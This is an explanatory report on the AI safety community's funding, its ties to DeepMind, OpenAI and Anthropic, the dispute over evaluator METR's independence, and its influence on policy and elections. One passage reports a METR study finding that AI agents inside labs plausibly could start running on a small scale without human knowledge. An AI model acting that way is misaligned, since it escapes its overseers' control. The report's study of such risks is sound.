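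Researchers who need a grant have good reason to propose what the largest funder, Coefficient, already likes. In early 2025 Coefficient published a detailed list of research directions it wanted to support. Its spending on technical safety then more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. A funder's choice of subjects can direct a lot of money, but it is harder to show that researchers dropped better ideas to get it, since many might have chosen these subjects anyway. The closest evidence is the opinion of one critic, Hendrycks, that grantmakers helped make mechanistic interpretability fashionable.

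Coefficient increasingly creates the work it wants to fund. Through its Project Tailwind programme, it looks for people to start ambitious safety organisations, and it encourages existing grantees to submit larger plans. In his letter, Berger warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

A dominant funder's mistakes can also leave good ideas unfunded. Suppose that any funder has a one-in-five chance of backing a good but unusual proposal. With one funder, 80% of such proposals go unfunded. With five funders who judge independently, the figure falls to 33% (0.8⁵), but it rises back towards 80% if the five share the same tastes. Coefficient says it expects to refuse many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Nobody appears to have tracked how many of its rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

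A large funder can also sustain an unusual idea. In 2019, Coefficient first funded the programme that became MATS, with a grant of $250,000. The programme was then a side project of some students, with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff.

Cremer and Kemp's testimony is still the main evidence that critics stay quiet for fear of losing grants. Some organisations, such as Epoch AI, do have a strong financial reason to be careful. Epoch, a research institute whose figures on AI progress journalists and officials often use, says it relies primarily on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from Coefficient between March and October 2026, and Coefficient has recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years. This dependence is not evidence that Epoch has softened any finding.

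### What happened when FTX collapsed

The field has lost one of its biggest donors. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. It aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year, and AI was among its main causes. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

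FTX's collapse also affected money that grantees had already received. In July 2022 the FTX Foundation gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation project later became the independent organisation METR. Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* reports that METR returned the sum in 2024 because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. A smaller organisation that had already spent its grant on salaries might have been unable to return it.

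AI safety survived the collapse and has since grown enormously, so a field that depends on a few major donors can survive losing one. But it still had Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), and losing that funder's main rival made researchers more reliant on it. If Coefficient had stopped giving in 2025, the other funders in the table would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total unchanged (554/154).

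### Does Moskovitz's Anthropic stake compromise METR?

METR, a non-profit, studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and named METR as an example. Two days later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, accused METR of being "on Anthropic's payroll".

Bass (2026) describes a loop in which Moskovitz's foundation, which owns Anthropic shares, funds both METR and journalism about AI risk. Frightening stories, he says, create demand for evaluators and publicity for Anthropic's models. As Anthropic grows, the foundation's shares rise in value and fund more of both. Bass argues that METR therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic, and that Congress should investigate. His post had drawn nearly five million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety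 watchdog conflicted* reported on it without checking whether it was true.

No one disputes that the stake exists. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit in early 2025. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Bass says it is the Good Ventures Foundation, which would fit Moskovitz's statement, quoted by Protos, that the shares are "entirely in our foundation". But the foundation's latest available tax filing groups private investments into general categories and does not mention Anthropic. Bass is probably right about the owner, though no public document confirms it.

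Bass is less careful about the size of the stake. He says it is worth more than $7.7 billion, but that is roughly the most it could be worth based on Forbes's estimate of its size. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the stake was worth $500 million, and later that it was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8% of that is $7.7 billion.

He also says that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The tax filing shows assets of $10.1 billion. If that included the stake at $500 million, the foundation had $9.6 billion in other assets, and a stake worth $7.7 billion would now be about 45% of the total. It could exceed half only if the other assets had shrunk. Even at 45%, the foundation would have a large interest in the company's success.

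Bass's account is weakest on the link between the foundation and METR. METR's published list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient is on it, though the list ends with "many others". Protos says both support METR but gives no amounts.

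METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that TED brings together. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes METR's plan to use the money to test whether AI systems can act on their own. Tallinn, also an early investor in Anthropic, is a smaller donor. His fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025, including a $428,000 promise to match other donations. METR has since announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. It also receives money from Longview's pooled funds, whose donors may include people with AI shares. These documents show that METR has many funders, some close to the community, but they do not show that it depends on Moskovitz.

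METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to its conflict-of-interest policy, it has also never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. It does use large amounts of free model access from the labs. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has acknowledged that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Barnes explained on the EA Forum that METR was then willing to take donations from individual lab employees, within limits. It now refuses all donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

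In answer to other parts of the charge, Moskovitz says he does not personally benefit from the shares, and Berger says the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. There can still be a conflict of interest if both statements are true, because a foundation whose shares rise has more to give away, and its staff may care about that as much as an investor cares about profit. Moskovitz could settle who owns the shares by naming the non-profit that holds them.

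Legal ownership would still not show that the foundation influenced METR's findings. METR would also have to fear losing the foundation's money, believe that the foundation wanted lenient reports, and write them. But Moskovitz said in a statement to the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing", although he had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

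METR's reports have also included unflattering findings. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers another case, in which METR questioned the method behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

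Bass's theory is consistent with all of these results, and no report could count against it, because a reassuring one would protect Anthropic and an alarming one would spread the fear that supposedly brings in money. A better test would be whether METR judges Anthropic more gently than OpenAI or Google when the evidence is similar.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a better case against METR that doesn't depend on Moskovitz. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. People also move between the field's funders and its evaluators.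 Cotra, whose forecasts many forum users relied on, left Coefficient in 2025 and now works at METR.

The terms of METR's access address some of this criticism. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect customer data and the like. This makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a report. But if Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whoever pays its salaries.

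### Paying for journalism

Bass's loop also depends on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI in established publications. The financial link is much clearer here than for METR. Protos found two direct grants from Coefficient totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tallinn's fund recommended another $783,000 that year, including $200,000 to match other donations. Tarbell says it does not let donors control its reporting.

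Funders who pay for more reporters to cover AI will probably increase the number of stories about AI risk, even if every reporter is free to reach their own conclusions. But newspapers might have hired some of these reporters anyway, and AI companies have given reporters plenty to write about in 2026. A fair test of Tarbell's influence would compare its reporters' work with that of colleagues who cover AI at the same publications.

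Transformer showed independence when its report on the field's insularity described a "tight circle of EA-aligned donors", even though Coefficient is its main funder. But readers cannot tell from one article which other stories its editors or reporters decided not to pursue.

### The money coming from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and employees may soon become the field's largest source of donations. The company raised more than $80 billion when it went public in November 2026, in what the New York Times called the biggest flotation ever. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the valuation of $965 billion, 1% of the company is worth about $9.7 billion, more than five times what all the funders in the table expected to give in 2026. The donors may prefer other causes, and nobody knows how much they will give to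 AI safety.

Coefficient says it does not know how much money will arrive or when, but it is already expanding organisations so that they can spend more later. Additional donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but would also tie more of its funding to one company's share price. A fall in that price could hit a hundred donors at once, much as the failure of FTX hit everyone it had promised to fund.

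Organizations that evaluate Anthropic would also find it harder to raise money that did not come from Anthropic. METR bans direct donations from frontier lab employees, but for the ban to work, pooled funds that support METR, such as Longview's, would have to keep those employees' money separate.

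## How much influence has the community had on AI companies?

Some of the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew rationalists or effective altruists before they started their companies. These ties are easy to document, but they don't show how much the community influenced the companies. That influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the community.

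If a rationalist introduces an entrepreneur to an investor, and the entrepreneur had a 70% chance of finding the money elsewhere, the introduction raises the company's chance of existing by 30 percentage points. If a rival then starts up in response, and it had a 50% chance of starting even without the first company, the introduction raises the rival's chance by only 15 points (0.3 × 0.5). One introduction therefore has a smaller effect on each later event in the chain, although a community that helps at several points can have a much larger total effect.

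The community could also have changed when a company started or how carefully it behaved without changing whether anyone built advanced AI.

### DeepMind's first investor

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had early links to Yudkowsky's circle. His doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, and in 2011 he told LessWrong that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. But he told TIME in 2023 that he had first made this forecast more than two decades earlier, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The idea cannot have come from LessWrong, which did not exist yet. He took the forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003 to study AI.

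The community's help with funding is easier to see. In 2010 Legg, the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. Few investors were interested. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backers.

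Thiel already supported the community. According to Forbes (2009), he had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000 and spoken at its conference in New York. Hassabis might have reached him some other way, but Thiel was one of very few rich investors who took AGI seriously at the time, so the community probably made a real difference to DeepMind's start. Its help mattered less as other investors became interested. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

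When DeepMind sold itself to Google for $650 million, its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues say that Facebook offered more money but refused these conditions. The LessWrong reviewer says that Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the founders gave up money because of their beliefs about AI.

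DeepMind's oversight board, which was meant to make the company safer, first met at SpaceX in August 2015. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and both helped to start OpenAI within months. Mallaby writes that they used what they had heard at the meeting to "double-cross" Hassabis, which would mean the meeting helped to create DeepMind's main rival.

### How fear of AI helped to start OpenAI

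Musk's interest in AI risk came partly from Hassabis. Over lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so humanity could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

At a party in July 2015, Elon Musk quarrelled about AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a programme for start-ups, and several researchers. They founded OpenAI at the end of that year. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk thought Page was dangerously wrong and was also angry about losing DeepMind, which he had tried to buy in 2014.

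OpenAI's founders now dispute how much safety mattered to them. Musk later sued the company for betraying its non-profit mission, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he presented himself in court as the defender of its original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Both men had a lot to gain if the court believed them, so their testimony is weak evidence of what they wanted in 2015.

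In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many of the people involved interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (full text in Smoking Robot, 2023).

The claim about DeepMind fits the reporting on Thiel. The claim about OpenAI depends on Altman's word, and he was probably teasing when he said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to bring AGI closer. Yudkowsky had been attacking Altman and his peers for endangering humanity, and regards OpenAI's launch as a disaster, so the remark was likely to annoy him.

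The claim is still plausible, because AGI had so few other supporters. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. When almost everyone considers a goal ridiculous, a small group that has discussed it seriously for years can have an unusually large influence on the few people willing to pursue it.

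### Why OpenAI's board fired Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, then agreed within five days to take him back. Many people saw the dispute as a fight between "doomers", who feared AI, and "accelerationists", who wanted to build it faster. According to Fortune (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent accelerationist, reacted that weekend as if events had proved him right.

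Two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's CEO, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism (EA). The board had six members, including Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, so the other two directors could not have removed him without Toner's and McCauley's votes. But directors without those ties might have voted the same way, so this doesn't show that EA caused the firing.

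Testimony in Musk's lawsuit suggests that they might not have. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced him, complained that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

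Fear of AI may have made the directors less willing to tolerate Altman's behaviour. McCauley testified that they increasingly doubted whether the non-profit board was really overseeing the company's commercial arm, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Someone who thinks a product could kill everyone has more reason to worry about being misled by the person in charge of it. But a board can fire a chief executive it distrusts without any view about human extinction, so EA explains at most part of the firing. The witnesses spoke more than two years later, when distrust was an easier motive to defend than ideology.

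Altman's return to OpenAI shows how little power those board seats gave the movement. The directors had the legal right to fire him, but investors put pressure on them and employees threatened to follow him out of the company.

### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to the community. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. He thought a $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial, and according to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and about 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021. The reporters say the group planned to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be done, under very tight controls.

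Amodei joined Giving What We Can in 2010 as an unknown graduate student, and was the 43rd person on its register. Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that at least 50 current and former employees, executives and investors of Anthropic have signed the organisation's 10% pledge. They include the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. The pledge shows a long-standing interest in effective giving, but it is weak evidence of anyone's views on AI, because the organisation focused on global poverty in its early years.

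Anthropic's early investors are stronger evidence of the community's influence. Tallinn, Moskovitz and, as The Standard notes, Bankman-Fried all backed the company before it had a product to sell. Two years after Anthropic's founding, Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion and Google $2 billion. The community's money therefore mattered most at the start, as it had for DeepMind.

Amodei now says that he is not part of EA, but people from the movement still join his company, Anthropic. Karnofsky works there, according to Khaleej Times. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his own move. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that examined the beliefs behind its spending, especially on AI. At Anthropic he went to work on the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and on the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Through him, the community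 has a direct way to influence a product that millions of people use, though his post cannot show which of Claude's traits would have been different without him.

Amodei and his colleagues might have left OpenAI over its commercial direction even if EA had never existed. But they would have found it harder to raise money and recruit staff for a company whose main selling point was caution. Of the three companies, Anthropic would probably have looked most different without the community.

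### Did the community speed up the race it feared?

Some members believe the community made AI arrive sooner, which by their own reasoning leaves less time to make it safe. In 2011, Legg gave a related warning that growing awareness of AI risk could start an arms race if companies or governments secretly panicked.

Habryka and Pace made the accusation as central members of the community in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Lightcone had opened shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. The rent was $70,000 a month, and about 500 to 600 people used the space in total. In January 2023, Habryka and Pace told the tenants that the offices would close, partly because they had come to doubt that helping this community grow was good for the world.

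Habryka wrote that the community had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and felt that it had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He gave several reasons:

- Talking about the danger had excited people about AGI, and many of them then raced to build it.
- People worried about AI risk had produced a large share of the progress towards AGI.
- Safety researchers had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Habryka guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so brought in a great deal of investment.
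- Anthropic's plan was to do advanced research in order to have a "seat at the table" when AI became dangerous. Unless its leaders were trustworthy, he thought, it was simply another company in the race. He said he was only slightly better at judging their character than he had been at judging the character of FTX's leaders.

Pace was unhappy that FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic had attracted the community's money and talent, while organisations he thought had better principles, including MIRI and CFAR, had closed or gone without support. A commenter under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* suggested that Anthropic's leaders were doing their work simply because they wanted to build a godlike AI before anyone else did.

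These were internal messages rather than a study, and Habryka repeatedly said how uncertain he was. He suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social world become more professional. He also acknowledged a gap in his argument about talent, since the community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and who might have worked on AGI anyway.

The release of ChatGPT is a better-documented example. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed it out in late 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, but they became less so after ChatGPT proved popular. If Mallaby is right, fear of competition from Anthropic, which was founded to be more careful than OpenAI, made OpenAI less careful.

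The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Habryka and Pace in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He agreed that the movements had been remarkably influential but was much happier about their influence. He argued that nobody can separate interest in AI safety from progress in AI, because people would not fund safety research if AI were not advancing. He also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists of all. In his view, voters and officials trust the national security establishment to deal with threats to a country's survival, so describing AI as such a threat would put that establishment in charge. He doubted that the Doomsters would like what it did. This prediction about governments, even if correct, would not show that the community had sped up AI before 2023.

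Commercial and technical forces might have produced much the same race without the rationalists. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise ordinary objects with surprising accuracy. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, offered the three of them $12 million to join. Instead, they held an auction among Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and Baidu. Hinton stopped it at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he wanted to work for Google. DeepMind, the only bidder with a link to Yudkowsky, had dropped out early.

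This is strong evidence that large companies would have competed over neural networks without the community, but weaker evidence that they would have aimed for AGI. A network that can recognise flowers and dogs is valuable to a search company whatever its managers think about superintelligence. Hinton dismissed Legg's forecasts until 2023, according to TIME. Without the community, the companies might have worked on narrower products for longer before anyone invested heavily in general systems.

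Mallaby leans towards thinking an AI race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because Musk and Altman seem to have started racing for personal reasons. Some race was very likely once neural networks began to work and companies could make money from them. Its timing and participants were less certain, and the community probably led to the first AGI companies being founded earlier, though nobody can say whether by months or by years.

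Even if the community did speed up AI, members disagree about whether the result is worse. Some think it is fortunate that the leading companies' founders worry about the technology, because the leaders might otherwise have been a trading firm or an ordinary corporate division that gave the danger no thought. Habryka would reply that humanity's chances improve with more time, and that worried founders are little help if they race anyway.

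### What the companies adopted, and what they refused

The companies have adopted many of the community's proposals that let them keep building AI. All three have had teams working on alignment, and Khaleej Times reports that EA has influenced safety staff at companies including OpenAI. Legg has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety and uses job interviews to see how applicants react to talk of AGI and its dangers. But a safety team doesn't necessarily make a company's products unusual. Legg told TIME in 2023 that the methods DeepMind was using to make its Gemini model behave were nothing special.

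Companies also publish frontier safety policies, which name dangerous capabilities and set out the protections required before a model that has them can be developed further or released. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Some companies let outsiders test their models, as Anthropic does with METR. Members of the community helped develop both practices, but a company might want them anyway, since they reassure customers and regulators.

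The companies have been much less willing to give up control. DeepMind's founders negotiated conditions with Google, but these did not stop Google from owning the whole company. OpenAI's non-profit board fired the chief executive but failed to keep him out. In October 2025 the company finished converting its for-profit business, a change that Musk asked the court to undo. No frontier lab has accepted Yudkowsky and MIRI's demand for a general halt to developing more capable AI.

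Anthropic came closest to promising a pause in AI development. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

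Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if it trained a model it could not yet make safe, whatever its rivals were doing. The new policy requires this only if Anthropic is well ahead, so the promise no longer applies when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

Anthropic's position has a reasonable defence. If the most careful developer stops while its rivals continue, it falls behind and the danger may be no smaller. DeepMind's founders also believed their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build the technology. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with this view, because no single company would fall behind in a joint slowdown. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise. Its founders had unusually close ties to the community, and they still gave up their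 most demanding safety commitment when keeping it might have meant losing to those competitors.

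## How much influence has the community had on governments?

The community has tried hard to influence governments because they can require every AI company to follow safety rules. Its donors pay for policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies, and for research at think tanks. Some members work in the institutes that governments set up to test AI models. Others run advocacy groups, and since 2025 supporters of AI safety have spent heavily on American elections.

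### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. A 1970 law lets non-profits fund such fellows, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also does so.

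When Chuck Schumer was Senate majority leader, each of his three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation.

Politico documented the placements and the payments, but its evidence of their effect was mostly critics' opinions. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. The senators' offices replied that fellows did not make policy. Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions, and Todd Young's said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Senators' offices would probably say this whether or not it was true, but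 a fellow's presence doesn't show that a bill would have been different without the fellow.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, but applicants could reasonably have concluded that an interest in these risks would help them.

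Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and licensing might protect large companies from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that such rules would burden only companies with vast resources. The two AI companies disagreed about licensing, so it is hard to say which policy the fellows would have promoted if they were there to serve them. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

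A stronger criticism is that the network of funded staff skews how policymakers discuss AI safety. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers said this in Politico's later report *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, and one called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided". When one donor pays for many of the few specialists in Congress, its priorities can dominate even if every fellow gives honest advice. Zwetsloot partly agreed, saying that government offices should ideally have permanent experts and not need his fellowship. Congress has not passed the licensing scheme.

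### RAND and Biden's executive order

The think tank RAND received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023, including $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a prominent effective altruist who had worked in President Biden's White House. That September he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

In April 2023 RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that the proposal was unfinished and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

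That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's October executive order on AI. The report relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on a researcher who knew about the drafting. According to Politico, RAND had promoted the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report information about them to the government. This is much better evidence of influence than the presence of a fellow, because it connects a particular organisation to a particular provision.

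It is harder to show that this influence depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, and former colleagues might have asked for their advice even if there had been no grant. The order also went well beyond the community's priorities. Tech Policy Press notes that the order covered civil rights and disruption to jobs as well as biosecurity, and treats it as the work of several groups with different ideas of safety.

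### Advisers to the British government

Politico's October article also said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. In September, Politico's European edition had reported that people close to the movement were shaping Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans. In November 2023 Sunak held the first international AI safety summit and announced an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models.

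Not everyone at the summit accepted its focus on catastrophe. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether an abusive partner's deepfake photographs of a woman were not "existential" for her.

The community's ties to the British government continued after Sunak left office. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported in August 2025 that the Labour government had appointed Jade Leung as the prime minister's AI adviser. She had been the institute's chief technology officer, and had earlier worked on AI governance at Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. The institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million.

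The community has influenced what British officials study and whom they hire more than what companies must do. Britain has not passed a law requiring companies to let the institute test their models, so "dominate" is still too strong a word for the community's effect on regulation.

### What California and New York passed

California's SB 1047 was the community's most ambitious attempt at a state law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties or enormous financial damage, and to be able to shut their models down. Tech Policy Press contrasts this idea of safety with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which addressed discrimination and other harms from ordinary use, so a model could meet either standard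 without meeting the other.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistle-blowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while industry groups argued for a single federal standard. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, has similar aims. AI safety groups supported it and technology investors fought it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

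The community therefore won disclosure rules after losing a bill with more demanding duties. Most leading companies already published safety policies, so the new laws largely make a voluntary practice compulsory. That still matters, because a company can no longer stop publishing. The community doesn't deserve all the credit for SB 53, since a panel of academics that Newsom appointed after his veto had also recommended more transparency.

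These campaigns drew opposition. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

### Federal policy since 2025

Years of funding for experts in Washington did not protect their main federal achievement from a change of president. President Trump rescinded Biden's order as soon as he returned to office. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that his administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. The institute survived, but the administration removed "safety" from its name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the prevailing view in the White House in May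 2026 was that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and striking down most state AI laws.

The administration then partly reversed itself. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews. The administration has also put export controls on models it considers dangerous. Safety advocates had wanted the government to examine models before release, but officials could have reached the same view by watching what the newest models could do.

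National security officials also had their own reasons to support some of the community's proposals. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points out that effective altruists and China hawks both tend to favour export controls on advanced chips. The hawks might well have secured these controls without the community's help.

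The community's funders have not backed every group that pushes its agenda. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for a strong federal AI law. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, wrote on the EA Forum that the usual donors would not pay for its work and that it would have to close within 30 days unless others stepped in. The donors may simply have preferred different lobbyists.

### Who spent more on the 2026 elections?

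Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a $100 million network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support candidates in both parties who were friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules, started a few months later to counter it.

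Public First has closer ties to Anthropic than to the forums. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic itself has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First. The company stipulated that this money could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

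The two networks move money among several committees. Leading the Future (2026) reported in its federal filing for January to March that it received $25.2 million, paid out $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that $13 million of those payments went to affiliated groups, which could spend it on campaigns. Adding Leading the Future's payments to those of its affiliates would count that money twice.

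Independent expenditures, the money a group spends directly to support or oppose candidates, avoid this problem. The table gives CNBC's totals, in millions of dollars, from federal filings up to 20 October 2026, as cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

| Groups | Primaries | General election | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | 26.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
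| Groups that want stronger safeguards | 32.1 | 6.9 | 39.0 |

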